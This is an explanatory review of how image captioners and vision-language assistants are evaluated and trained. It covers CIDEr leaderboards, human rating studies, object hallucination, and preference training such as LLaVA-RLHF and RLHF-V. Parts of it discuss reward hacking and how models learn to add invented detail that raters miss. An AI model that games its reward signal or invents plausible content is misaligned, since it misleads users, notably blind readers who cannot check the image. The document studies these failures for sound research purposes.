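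| Near-domain | 84.6 | 74.2 |
| Out-of-domain | 91.6 | 66.7 |
| All | 85.3 | 73.1 |

Agrawal and colleagues believed that nocaps was the only captioning benchmark on which people still outscored the best models. On COCO, their UpDown model scored 116.2 on CIDEr for validation images, while people scored 85.4 for test images.

People ranked first by CIDEr on nocaps because the captioners so often failed to name the main subject. An UpDown captioner trained only on COCO had a CIDEr score of 30.1 on the out-of-domain images. It had never learned words for most of what these images showed, and typical wording couldn't make up for so many missing nouns. The problem barely affected BLEU-4 scores. Over all the test images, people scored 19.5 on BLEU-4 and the COCO-only captioner scored 19.2, while the improved captioner that came closest to people on CIDEr scored 18.4.

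People lost their lead on nocaps within about a year, when *VIVO* (2020) reported that its best results surpassed the human CIDEr score on the whole dataset. The paper describes a Microsoft captioner that first learns to match image regions with the object labels in Open Images, which teaches it words for objects that COCO's captions never mention.

Claims that machines now describe pictures as well as people depend on what the metric measures. A CIDEr score above the human one means that the machine's captions were more like the ten references than an eleventh person's were. As the example of the girl shows, a captioner can do this by leaving out whatever the writers disagreed about. *VIVO* also compares the objects in its captions with the labels for each image, which is closer to checking the facts. But it uses this measure to compare its captioner with another one, OSCAR, and bases its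 claim about people on CIDEr.

Captioners continued to compete on CIDEr and SPICE. *NOC-REK* (2022), which uses both metrics to compare captioners, reports overtaking VIVO and VinVL on the nocaps leaderboard in October 2021. Its method retrieves words for objects that may be in the image and rewards the captioner for using them. The paper acknowledges that some of the retrieved words are wrong. The reward could therefore encourage the captioner to name objects that are not in the image as well as objects that are, and neither CIDEr nor SPICE would be a good way to detect this.

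### Checking captions against the photographs

Kasai and colleagues designed their rating method, THumB, to find out how good the human captions were. They took 500 random images from the Karpathy test set. For each image, they collected one of its five human captions and the captions from four captioning models: UpDown, Unified-VLP, VinVL-base and VinVL-large. The last three were pretrained on millions of images.

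THumB scores each caption from 1 to 5 on precision and separately on coverage, which Kasai and colleagues call recall. A caption gets a 4 for precision if it has small faults, such as calling a red suitcase pink, or includes details that the photograph neither confirms nor contradicts. To judge coverage, raters often asked themselves what picture the caption would lead a reader to imagine. A caption that fits many very different pictures should get a low coverage score.

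Raters penalize a misnamed object only once. If a caption calls an otter a dog, they take points off its precision score, then score its coverage as if it had said "otter". This rule doesn't apply to an invented object, since nothing in the photograph corresponds to it. The total is the average of the precision and coverage scores, minus small deductions for bad English, needless length, or offensive or subjective remarks about people's appearance.

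Four of the paper's authors did all the rating. They saw the captions for each image in random order, without knowing where each came from. One person scored them, and a second checked the scores and changed any that seemed wrong. Agreement between the two was 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for coverage, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It would probably have been lower if the second rater had not seen the first one's scores. More reassuringly, a third rater checked 100 random captions and changed nothing.

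| Captions by | Precision | Coverage | Total | CIDEr | SPICE | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 111.5 | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 141.8 | 26.4 | 33.3 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 138.4 | 25.6 | 32.3 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 128.5 | 24.3 | 31.6 |
| UpDown | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 110.7 | 21.0 | 28.4 |

Apart from people, the four captioners rank in the same order on the metrics as they did with the raters. Human captions score about the same on CIDEr as UpDown's, which the raters liked least, and they score lowest on BLEU. The 0.31-point gap between people and VinVL-large in the raters' totals is much too large to be chance, since the 90% confidence intervals are only 0.03 or 0.04 points either way.

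Human captions outscore VinVL-large's by 0.28 points on precision and 0.38 on coverage. This matters for the claim that leaderboards favour captions with invented objects, because most of the human advantage missing from leaderboard rankings was extra content, and the rest was greater accuracy. The precision gap is still substantial. VinVL-large's captions fell short of a perfect precision score by 0.46 points on average, about two and a half times the human shortfall of 0.18. On coverage, their shortfall was about 1.6 times the human one. THumB's precision score also penalises wrong colours, numbers and relations, so these figures don't show how much of the shortfall comes from invented objects.

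CIDEr can miss a difference in coverage, as its scores for a photograph of a fire hydrant show. One machine caption was "A red fire hydrant spewing water on a street", and another was the same except for "spraying" in place of "spewing". Both are accurate but leave out a rainbow in the picture, so the raters gave each of them 5 for precision and 3 for coverage. CIDEr gave the first 139.2 and the second 205.2. A caption written by a person mentioned the rainbow and received 5 for both precision and coverage, but its CIDEr score was 120.5.

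Another photograph shows broccoli and pasta. Three of the four captioners wrote the same sentence, "A plate of pasta and broccoli on a table," and the raters took off a point for the table, which they considered a hallucination. Adding "on a table" to a caption about a plate of food is safe if the aim is to match other people's captions.

Kasai and colleagues also calculated how strongly the metrics' scores for individual captions correlated with the raters' scores.

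| Metric | Precision, machine captions only | Coverage, machine captions only | Precision, with human captions | Coverage, with human captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| CIDEr | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| CLIPScore | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

All of these correlations are weak. Even among machine captions, CIDEr accounts for about 7% of the variation in precision and 3% in coverage. BLEU and CIDEr correlate more strongly with precision than with coverage, which is consistent with the 2015 judgements, where both metrics correlated with correctness but not with detail.

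Every metric had a correlation below 0.1 with fluency. This is weak evidence about the metrics, because almost every caption was fluent. The average deduction for bad English was only 0.01 points, and a metric can't correlate strongly with something that hardly varies. The machines' captions had more typical wording, but better English doesn't explain how they overtook people on the leaderboard, since the fluency deductions were tiny for both.

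THumB's raters had designed the method themselves, and they may sometimes have recognised a human caption by its style. The captioners are from 2021 or earlier. The images came from COCO, so the study can't show whether VIVO's captions on nocaps were better or worse than people's. It does show that a captioner can score 30 CIDEr points above people while writing less accurate and less complete captions.

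### Why the leaderboard hid invented objects

The most obvious explanation is that the metrics don't use the image. Anderson and colleagues said so when they introduced SPICE, and treated caption scoring as a purely linguistic task. Cui and colleagues suggest that metric designers avoided images because the similarity between an image and a text is hard to measure.

Adding the image doesn't necessarily help, though. In Kasai and colleagues' tests, CLIPScore, which uses the image, tracked precision less closely than CIDEr did. They also tested a version of CLIPScore that uses references, with and without the image. On machine captions, adding the image lowered the metric's correlation with precision from 0.42 to 0.34 and raised its correlation with coverage from 0.14 to 0.27. The image apparently helped the metric detect omissions that the references shared, but not mistakes. A metric needs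 to check the particular things a caption mentions, which a general measure of similarity to the picture may not do.

Another reason is that, for years, CIDEr and hallucination rates mostly improved together, as Rohrbach and colleagues observed in 2018. In their published averages, the correlation between CIDEr and CHAIRs is −0.90 across the seven captioners they tested after ordinary training and −0.86 across the five they tested after CIDEr training, so captioners with higher CIDEr scores generally invented fewer objects. Both figures come from very few captioners, but they suggest that a researcher comparing designs with the same kind of training would have had little reason to distrust CIDEr.

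The correlation weakens to −0.61 when all 12 results from the two groups are combined, as they are on a leaderboard, because CIDEr training raised both the scores and the hallucination rates of several captioners. The captioner with the highest CIDEr score, 120.6, named an absent object in 10.4% of its captions. Neural Baby Talk had the lowest rate, 7.4%, but scored only 105.1.

COCO's test images resemble its training images, so testing on them also understated how often captioners would name absent objects in less familiar images. Rohrbach and colleagues tried a version of COCO in which the training captions leave out certain objects that appear in the test images. The share of TopDown's captions that named an absent object (CHAIRs) rose from 8.4% to 12.1%. But unfamiliar test images only partly solve the problem if the metric stays the same, as VinVL's results on nocaps showed.

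Researchers used CIDEr, the leaderboard's own metric, to build their captioners even before anyone trained on it directly. Vinyals and colleagues used it to choose settings for their 2015 entry, and found that changing the beam size improved their CIDEr score more than any other single change. From 2016 onwards, researchers also trained captioners to maximize CIDEr. But CIDEr training can't explain why machines first outranked people. Several had done so in 2015, before self-critical training existed, and the UpDown captioner that scored 116.2 on COCO in Agrawal and colleagues' tests had no CIDEr training either. CIDEr training matters more for invented objects, because it could raise both a captioner's rank and its hallucination rate.

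On the 2015 leaderboard, higher scores on four metrics were closer to one piece of evidence than to four. CIDEr's correlation was 0.98 with METEOR, 0.91 with ROUGE and 0.87 with BLEU-4. All four metrics compared captions with the same references, so an entry that did well on one usually did well on the others.

The tests that researchers used to justify metrics had a similar weakness, because they relied on old captions. *LCEval* (2020) proposed a new metric and compared its scores with the judgements of 12 entries from the 2015 challenge. *CLIPScore* (2021) used three collections of ratings for single captions, two from 2013 and one from 2015. The 2013 collections, from Flickr8K, contain no machine-written captions. Instead, a search program paired captions written by people with photographs, often the wrong ones. A bad caption in such a test usually describes another scene. A metric can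 reject such a caption without being able to detect one invented object, such as a bench, in an otherwise correct sentence.

In 2015, SPICE was the only metric that ranked people first, but in Kasai and colleagues' later tests it ranked people below three of the four captioners. The references could explain part of this, since SPICE had 40 per image in 2015 and four in the later test. But the captioners had also changed, and Kasai and colleagues argue that researchers should keep updating their metrics as captioners improve.

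More frequent human evaluation could have caught the problem earlier. Rohrbach and colleagues noted in 2018 that few researchers had people judge their final captioning models. Cost is part of the reason. The 255,000 judgements collected in 2015 covered only 17 sets of captions, including the human ones and a random set. Chen and colleagues had hoped for new judgements every year, but *LCEval* was still using the 2015 ones five years later. But smaller studies can be enough. Kasai and colleagues needed four careful raters and 2,500 captions to show that the leaderboard ranked human captions too low.

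Rankings also depend on what the judges are asked. The 2015 organisers scored correctness separately but chose the winners by the two questions about overall quality. Among the five best machine entries, MSR Captivator scored highest for correctness and lowest for detail, and it finished third.

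## What people reward when they rate captions

Kasai and colleagues' raters scored precision and coverage separately and checked one another's work. Most human ratings of captions are much quicker. A crowdworker or app user looks at a picture, reads one or two captions, and gives an overall score or picks the better one, with no rubric or training in finding errors. If these raters prefer a detailed, fluent caption to an accurate one, their ratings have the same weakness as CIDEr.

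Raters might reward a false caption because they overlook an invented object and give the caption credit for it, or because they notice the object but don't mind much, since they like the rest of the caption. Better instructions can help raters find errors but can't easily change what they want from a caption, so the two problems need different remedies.

### Raters who marked invented objects down

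The best-known crowd ratings are evidence against the claim. Rohrbach and colleagues collected them in 2018 for 500 random COCO test images, each captioned by five models: TopDown before and after CIDEr training, Neural Baby Talk, and Shetty and colleagues' captioner with and without adversarial training. For each image, three Mechanical Turk workers scored the captions from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) according to their own preference, and the human score was the average of their scores.

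For each image, Rohrbach and colleagues correlated a metric's scores for the five captions with the human scores, then averaged the correlations over all images. They repeated this after adding 1 to the metric's score for each caption with no invented objects. In another version, they instead added 1 minus the share of the caption's objects that were invented.

| Score compared with the ratings | CIDEr | METEOR | SPICE |
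|---|---|---|---|
| Metric alone | 0.282 | 0.269 | 0.248 |
| Plus 1 if nothing is invented | 0.321 | 0.299 | 0.277 |
| Plus 1 minus the invented share | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.281 |

The bonus brought all three metrics closer to the workers' ratings, even though it is a crude rule. If the workers had ignored invented objects, or liked them, the bonus would have made the match worse. It is large enough that, on CIDEr's usual scale, where a typical score is about 1, it would put most captions with an invented object at the bottom of their group of five.

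The gain of 0.04 for CIDEr looks small partly because the bonus can change the correlation on only some of the images. If none of an image's five captions contains an invented object, all five get the same bonus and the correlation doesn't change. This would happen for about 60% of images if the five captioners made errors independently at their published hallucination rates. The whole gain would then come from the other 40%, where it would average about 0.1. But captioners tend to make errors on the same difficult images, so the bonus probably affects fewer images, with a larger average gain on those.

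Comparing captions of the same image also rules out the possibility that workers gave low scores because the photographs were confusing. But the result doesn't show how many points workers took off for an invented object. A worker might take off half a point for a bench that isn't there and add a whole point for two correct details elsewhere in the caption. Some low scores may also reflect omissions, because a captioner that calls a dog a cat has failed to mention the dog.

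Rohrbach and colleagues also report that human judges in the 2017 Large Scale Movie Description Challenge cared more about whether a description was correct than about how specific it was.

People can also find wrong objects when that is their task. When Shekhar and colleagues tested people on FOIL, the majority answer of three people was right 93% of the time, which implies that each person was right about 84% of the time if they judged independently. But FOIL's captions are short, and its errors involve prominent objects.

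### More information or just more words

Detailed captions are usually long, so raters who seem to like detail may only like length. To separate the two, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, had GPT-4o-mini write two longer versions of each human caption they took from COCO. The padded version repeated the same information in more words, and the composite version merged the content of all five human captions for the image.

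One of the original captions mentions three girls playing a video game together. The padded version adds only phrases such as "in the current situation", while the composite adds that the girls are young, sitting next to each other and playing on a Nintendo Wii.

Kapur and colleagues recruited 30 people online, who each made 30 choices between two descriptions of an image. When they compared a composite with a padded caption, the two were similar in length. The participants preferred the composites to both the padded captions and the short originals, and differences in length, word frequency or reading difficulty didn't explain their choices. In a second experiment, people again chose the composites when asked which description was more specific.

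The participants therefore weren't rewarding length, but the instructions had warned them that a long description may contain less information than a short one and asked them to take this into account. Kapur and colleagues included the warning because raters often use length as a shortcut for judging other qualities. People who compare two chatbot answers usually get no such warning, so the experiment shows only that people can look past length when warned about it.

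The experiment also provides little evidence about false detail, because the composites combined statements that people had written while looking at the picture. Kapur and colleagues did alter one detail in each of 37 composites, but they tested these captions with CLIPScore, not with people. Their participants may have wanted true information or anything that sounded informative.

### Less faithful but better overall

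In *Improving Image Captioning by Mimicking Human Reformulation Feedback at Inference-time* (2025), Berger, Abend and colleagues come closer to testing false detail. They showed crowdworkers a photograph and a machine caption and asked them to correct errors, including invented objects, wrong words and missing key elements, while changing as little as possible.

The workers left about 17% of the captions unchanged. In a sample of 100 that they changed, 73 corrections added something, 43 replaced something and only six removed something, as some captions had more than one kind of change. All the changes in the sample were valid, so the workers weren't careless. The captions may have contained few invented objects to remove, and a worker can also fix an invented object by replacing it. Still, when asked to correct captions, the workers most often made them more complete.

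Berger and colleagues trained a network to imitate these corrections and used it to rewrite captions from other captioners. Three raters then compared the original and rewritten versions, without knowing which was which. They worked on site rather than online and answered five questions about each pair:

- Which caption includes less content that isn't in the image (faithfulness)?
- Which covers more of the image (completeness)?
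- Which uses fewer incorrect words for objects and activities (accuracy)?
- Which gives more properties of the main objects, such as colour (detail)?
- Which is the better description overall?

A caption won on a question if at least two of the three raters chose it. For four weak captioners, the rewritten captions did better on every question and won overall in 76% of pairs. These results don't separate the effect of accuracy from that of detail, because both improved.

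They do diverge for BLIP, a stronger captioner whose captions left less to correct. The raters compared 50 pairs from COCO and 50 from Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs. The table shows how the rewritten captions did. An asterisk marks differences unlikely to be due to chance, and the last column gives the raters' agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Question | COCO | Flickr30k | Agreement |
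|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | better* | better* | 0.55 |
| Detail | better* | better | 0.44 |
| Faithfulness | worse | worse* | 0.37 |
| Accuracy | worse | worse | 0.34 |
| Overall | better* | better* | 0.47 |

The rewriting added some false information. The raters had a separate question about false content for every pair, and they noticed enough of it to mark the rewritten captions down for faithfulness, at least on Flickr30k. They still judged those captions better overall.

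Raters could produce this result without ever preferring a detailed but false caption to an accurate one. Suppose that rewriting adds a true detail to 30 of 50 captions, adds a false one to 12, and leaves 8 unchanged. Raters who reject every caption with a false detail would choose the rewritten version 30 times and the original 12 times. The rewritten captions would then be more complete, less faithful and better overall.

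The totals that Berger and colleagues report for each question are consistent with both explanations. Telling the explanations apart would require knowing which caption raters preferred overall in the pairs where they found the new one less faithful. A more direct experiment would add a single detail, known in advance to be true or false, to a caption and ask people which version they preferred.

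Under either explanation, ranking captioners by overall preference would favour the rewritten captions without showing that more of them contained something false. Although raters preferred the rewritten captions, rewriting lowered BLIP's CIDEr score on the full test sets by 3.2% on COCO and 2.2% on Flickr30k, presumably because the additions often didn't match the references.

The result also depends on how many errors the captioner makes to begin with. When Berger and colleagues applied the same method to a German captioner that made many mistakes, faithfulness and accuracy improved most clearly. The rewritten German captions were shorter than the originals, while the rewritten English ones were longer.

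### Errors that raters miss

Better evidence that casual raters overlook errors comes from text without images. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, collected 900 texts, most written by language models, that summarised news articles, described products from their specifications or explained how to do something. One group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the texts for ten kinds of error.

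Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistencies with the source material lowered it much less. Bad English had no measurable effect because fewer than 1% of the texts contained any. The same is probably true of captions, since Kasai and colleagues also found almost no bad English to penalise. When nearly every caption is fluent, fluency can't explain why a rater prefers one to another, though it can still make a false caption convincing.

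In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write either confidently, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the paper's three authors carefully checked a sample of 300 texts to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the authors did, and they missed more of them in the confident texts. They thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written with no instruction about tone, but the authors found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

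The authors' labels aren't a perfect standard, since they knew what they were testing. The texts also differ from captions, because a worker may have to look up a claim about sloe gin, whereas the evidence for a caption is right beside it. But the workers also missed inconsistencies they could have found by comparing the text with the source material on their screens, which is much like checking a caption against a photograph.

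Captions usually sound confident. A captioner that assigns a 60% probability to a dog being in the image writes "with a dog", as it would if the probability were 100%, so raters can't tell from the wording which parts to check.

A small extension of the earlier calculation for CIDEr shows how much missed errors matter. Suppose a captioner considers adding an object that has a probability p of being in the picture. A rater raises the score by G for an object that seems right and lowers it by C for one that is clearly wrong. The rater notices a false object with probability q, and otherwise gives it the same credit as a true one. Adding the object raises the average score if

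G × [p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)] > C × (1 − p) × q

which is the same as

p > 1 − G ÷ [q × (G + C)]

If the rater notices every false object, q is 1 and the condition becomes p > C ÷ (G + C), as it was for CIDEr. The table shows how sure the captioner must be for a guess to raise the expected rating. It covers first a strict rater, who takes off nine times as much for a false object as they add for a true one, and then a lenient rater, who takes off as much as they add.

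| False objects the rater notices | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | any guess pays |
| 20% | 50% | any guess pays |
| 10% | any guess pays | any guess pays |

A strict rater who notices only a fifth of the invented objects has the same effect as a lenient rater who notices them all. Ratings can therefore reward guessing even if every rater puts accuracy first. This also reconciles the 2018 crowd ratings with the claim about casual raters. The crowd workers apparently gave lower scores to captions with invented objects, but if they caught only some of those objects, the penalty may still have been too small to make guessing a bad strategy.

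Longer captions give raters more to check. For *VELA*, Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of machine captions that averaged 101 words. At least three people rated each caption for descriptiveness (how much of the image it covers), relevance (whether its objects, attributes and relations are right) or fluency. To see how well one person can do this alone, the researchers had six more people each rate about a hundred captions and compared their ratings with the pooled ones.

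They measured agreement with a form of Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of caption pairs that two sets of ratings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.5 means that the two sets put three pairs in four in the same order. For relevance, individual raters' agreement with the pooled ratings averaged 0.47 on one test set and 0.53 on the other. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives 0.41 and 0.51.) Agreement was similar for descriptiveness, at 0.56 and 0.49, but only about 0.24 for fluency.

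A single person's rating of accuracy is therefore useful but noisy, though not clearly noisier than a rating of completeness. By contrast, Berger and colleagues' raters agreed least about accuracy and faithfulness when they judged BLIP's captions, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind of error. Neither result shows which raters were right. Agreement with pooled ratings doesn't show this either, because someone who misses an invented object counts as agreeing with the crowd if most of the crowd missed it too.

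### Readers who cannot see the picture

People with impaired vision often can't check a caption against the photograph, so in the calculation above, their chance of noticing a false object is close to zero unless something else reveals the error.

*Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) describes observations of six blind or visually impaired people with captioned social media images, followed by an online experiment with 100 more. The six placed a lot of trust in the captions. When a caption didn't fit the context of an image, they filled in details of their own to make sense of it. For example, if a friend posts about a walk in the mountains and the caption mentions a man with a surfboard, a blind reader may conclude that the friend stopped at a lake on the way, even though a sighted reader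 would see that the caption is wrong.

How much people trust a description seems to depend on what is at stake. *The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions on Photo-Sharing Experiences* (2018) reports a seven-day diary study of people with visual impairments, who used a version of the Facebook app that described their own photos. The descriptions helped participants recall memories and organise their pictures. But participants didn't fully trust them when about to share a photo, and preferred to ask a sighted person, perhaps because posting the wrong picture is more embarrassing than misfiling it. They may also have been harder to mislead about photos they had taken themselves.

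According to Rohrbach and colleagues' summary of MacLeod and colleagues' findings, some blind people prefer captions that cover more of the image, while others prefer captions that are correct. Someone browsing a friend's holiday pictures may reasonably accept an occasional false detail in return for a fuller description, but the same person would probably want more accuracy for the label on a medicine bottle.

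Blind users can therefore say how they want a captioner to balance the two, and sighted raters can't decide this for them. But blind users' satisfaction ratings can't show whether a captioner meets their standard, because an invented object that fits the context will please them as much as a real one. An evaluation needs sighted people to check the facts and blind people to decide how much each kind of error matters.

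Kapur and colleagues tried to approximate this with a single group by asking people who could see the image to choose the description they would prefer to receive if they couldn't. This encourages raters to think about what a description needs to convey, but they still have to imagine someone else's needs and may forget to check whether the description is accurate.

### How the question changes the answer

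Raters asked for an overall score must each decide what matters and how closely to look. This probably explains some of the disagreement between these studies. Rohrbach and colleagues asked which caption people preferred, while Shekhar and colleagues asked whether a caption was correct, which people can answer only by looking for errors. Berger and colleagues detected the loss of faithfulness in BLIP's captions only because they asked about it separately from which description was better.

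Asking raters about each quality of a text separately doesn't make their answers fully independent. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some texts that a model had written in response to a different request. Such a text may be entirely true, and workers were told to judge facts independently of the request. The workers correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of a text and let it influence their other judgements. The same habit could favour false detail in captions, because a rich description makes a good first impression and the rater then looks less hard for mistakes.

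A rubric that defines each score can reduce this. On Matsuda and colleagues' scale for relevance, a 5 is for a caption without errors, and a 3 is for one with significant inaccuracies that is still partly correct. Ordinary internet users working from these definitions penalised the invented objects in one caption, which described the main parts of a scene but added a bench and two parked cars that weren't there. Its pooled score for relevance was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, or just under 3 on the original scale.

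The rubric also determines which errors don't count. Matsuda and colleagues told raters to leave out proper nouns, so a caption that names the wrong mountain isn't marked down. This is sensible if raters can't identify mountains, but it means a captioner could invent names without affecting its score.

The time raters spend on each caption matters too, although none of these studies varied it. Berger and colleagues paid workers ten cents to check and correct a caption, which they estimated took five to 30 seconds. Kapur and colleagues' participants averaged ten minutes for 30 choices, or at most 20 seconds each to look at a picture and compare two descriptions. That is enough for a short caption, but a 100-word caption takes about 25 seconds just to read at a normal speed. Matsuda and colleagues discarded responses that came back too quickly, which removes the worst cases but doesn't ensure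 that the remaining raters checked every object.

Researchers often use several raters to make up for hasty ones, and how well this works depends on how they combine the answers. Suppose each of three raters has a 40% chance of noticing an invented cat. If the majority decides, at least two must notice it, which happens only 35% of the time, less often than with one rater alone. If each has a 70% chance, the majority notices the cat 78% of the time. Averaging the scores avoids this loss, because a single rater who notices the cat still lowers the average by a third of the full penalty.

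Neither way of combining answers corrects an error that most raters share. If a confident sentence misleads nearly everyone, a hundred raters will give it a precise score that is too high. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several worked examples and a trained group of raters, which they expect to reduce the bias but not remove it. For captions, a cheaper safeguard is to include some with a known false object and count how many the raters catch. This gives researchers a direct estimate of q for the people whose ratings they intend to use.

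## Human preferences as the training signal for vision-language assistants

Developers also train models on human ratings, and a model can learn to make any kind of error that the raters do not penalize. Since 2023, researchers have used this method on vision-language assistants, which are language models that can answer questions about images or describe them at length.

### How preference training works

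The assistant first learns by imitating example answers. It then writes two answers to the same question about an image, and a rater picks the better one. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network called a reward model learns to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other:

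chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then tunes the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly, much as self-critical training tuned captioners to CIDEr. This tuning usually includes a penalty, like MOCHa's, for drifting too far from the original model.

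Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It treats the assistant's own probabilities as a score:

r = β × log(probability of the answer now ÷ its probability before tuning)

The constant β controls how far the assistant may drift. Training raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

Suppose an assistant gives two answers about the photograph of the girl on the couch:

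- Answer A: "A girl is reading a blue book on a couch with a dog beside her. There is a clock behind them. A cup of tea stands on the coffee table."
- Answer B: "A girl is reading a book on a couch with a dog beside her."

Answer A mentions a cup that isn't in the image, but it also correctly mentions the clock, the coffee table and the colour of the book, which B leaves out. A rater might choose A after missing the error, or after deciding that the correct details outweigh it. Either way, the training data records only that A was preferred. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in an answer, so it reinforces the mention of the cup with the same weight as the mention of the clock. The assistant can learn that mentioning the cup was a mistake only from other comparisons, in which an answer lost because it invented an object.

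A reward model can reward a false detail even if raters notice every error. Suppose raters add 0.5 points for each correct detail and subtract 0.65 for the cup. Answer A then scores 0.85 points more than B, and by the formula above, about 70% of raters choose it. If every comparison follows this pattern and the reward model can't distinguish the false detail from the other three extra details, its best fit is to divide the 0.85 points equally, at about 0.21 points each. The assistant then earns a reward for mentioning the cup, even though raters penalized it.

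### LLaVA-RLHF

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, describe what they believe was the first successful use of RLHF on a vision-language assistant. They started from LLaVA, which had learned from conversations that GPT-4 wrote from text descriptions of images. They trained it further on questions, answers and captions from people. Crowdworkers then compared 10,000 pairs of its answers, at a cost of $3,000.

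The workers weren't giving casual overall preferences. Their instructions put accuracy first, and they had to say which answer contained fewer hallucinations before considering which was more helpful. Even so, a choice between whole answers can credit a false sentence. In one worked example from the instructions, the first answer wrongly mentions an Apple store and parked vehicles in a crowded street, and the second describes a man with an umbrella that nobody is holding. The second is the right choice because it has fewer errors, so a reward model that learns from this choice learns to prefer an answer with an invented umbrella. (Another worked example, as the paper prints it, marks the answer with an error as the one with fewer hallucinations, and its own explanation contradicts the label.)

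The reward model began as a copy of the assistant and had the same trouble relating text to images. In early experiments by Sun and colleagues, it sometimes missed hallucinations. Such misses can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing better by human standards. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model text about each image, such as the five human captions for a COCO photograph. They also lowered the reward for long answers and for wrong answers to questions with a known solution.

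The table shows how these changes affected the smaller assistant, which has 7 billion parameters. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers relative to those of a text-only GPT-4. On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers to 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, with object names and a human answer for reference. Higher scores are better on both benchmarks.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
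|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF with image text and penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF raised the general score by seven points but did not change the hallucination score. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the assistant's tendency to write longer answers instead of more accurate ones. They say users may like longer answers, although the extra text tends to introduce more hallucinations.

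The paper's abstract reports a 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench over other assistants. The improvement is smaller when measured against the same assistant just before preference training.

| Version | Score, 7B | Hallucination rate, 7B | Score, 13B | Hallucination rate, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 1.55 | 76% | 1.11 | 84% |
| With added human data | 1.76 | 67% | 2.43 | 55% |
| After preference training | 2.05 | 68% | 2.53 | 57% |

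Hallucinations became less frequent when the assistant learned from more human-made data. The original 13B model's 84% hallucination rate is inflated, because the benchmark's makers picked questions that it got wrong. Preference training didn't reduce hallucinations further, and the one or two answers it changed out of 96 could be chance. The scores still rose, presumably because informative answers also earn credit.

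Later tests of LLaVA-RLHF were no more favorable. Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, tested it on Object HalBench, which applies a version of CHAIR to detailed descriptions of COCO images. The 7B version named an absent object in 52.6% of its answers, compared with 51.3% for plain LLaVA-1.5, a newer assistant without preference training. The 13B version did better than its plain counterpart, at 36.3% against 44.6%. But on AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, both sizes did worse than plain LLaVA-1.5. The two model families have different starting points, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of preference training.

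### RLHF-V

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that asking annotators to choose between whole answers is a poor way to collect feedback. Long answers tend to have different strengths and faults, so annotators often can't agree on a ranking. Even when one answer is clearly better, choosing it doesn't show what the correct answer would have been. And because the two answers differ in many ways, the assistant may learn to copy something that merely accompanies good answers, such as particular words.

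Their annotators corrected answers instead of ranking them. They rewrote only the false segments, and training treated the corrected version as preferred to the original. For answer A, an annotator might change the last sentence to "The coffee table is empty." The rest of the answer stays the same, so the preference can only be about the cup. CIDEr did well on the FOIL pairs for a similar reason.

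The data covered only 1,400 prompts, with answers from an assistant called Muffin. On average, an answer had 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

Yu and colleagues also changed DPO to concentrate on the corrected words:

score of an answer = (sum over unchanged words + 5 × sum over corrected words) ÷ (number of unchanged words + 5 × number of corrected words)

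The sums are of the words' log-probabilities, and the division keeps longer answers from gaining an advantage.

On Object HalBench, the share of answers with an invented object fell from 50.5% for Muffin to 12.2% for RLHF-V, and the share of object mentions that were false fell from 24.5% to 7.5%. The abstract gives a smaller reduction, 34.8%, from a test in which people checked 146 answers and found invented objects in 33.6% of Muffin's answers and 21.9% of RLHF-V's. In that test, the share of answers with any kind of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%.

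The same 146 questions show which parts of the method mattered.

| Version | Answers with an invented object | Answers with any hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6% | 74.7% |
| After training on human answers to short questions only | 34.3% | 65.1% |
| With corrections and ordinary DPO | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| With corrections and weighted DPO (RLHF-V) | 21.9% | 55.5% |
| RLHF-V after imitating GPT-4V | 45.2% | 75.3% |

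Half of the overall improvement came from ordinary training on human answers to short questions, but this training did not reduce invented objects. That reduction came entirely from the corrections. The special weighting made a difference of three answers out of 146.

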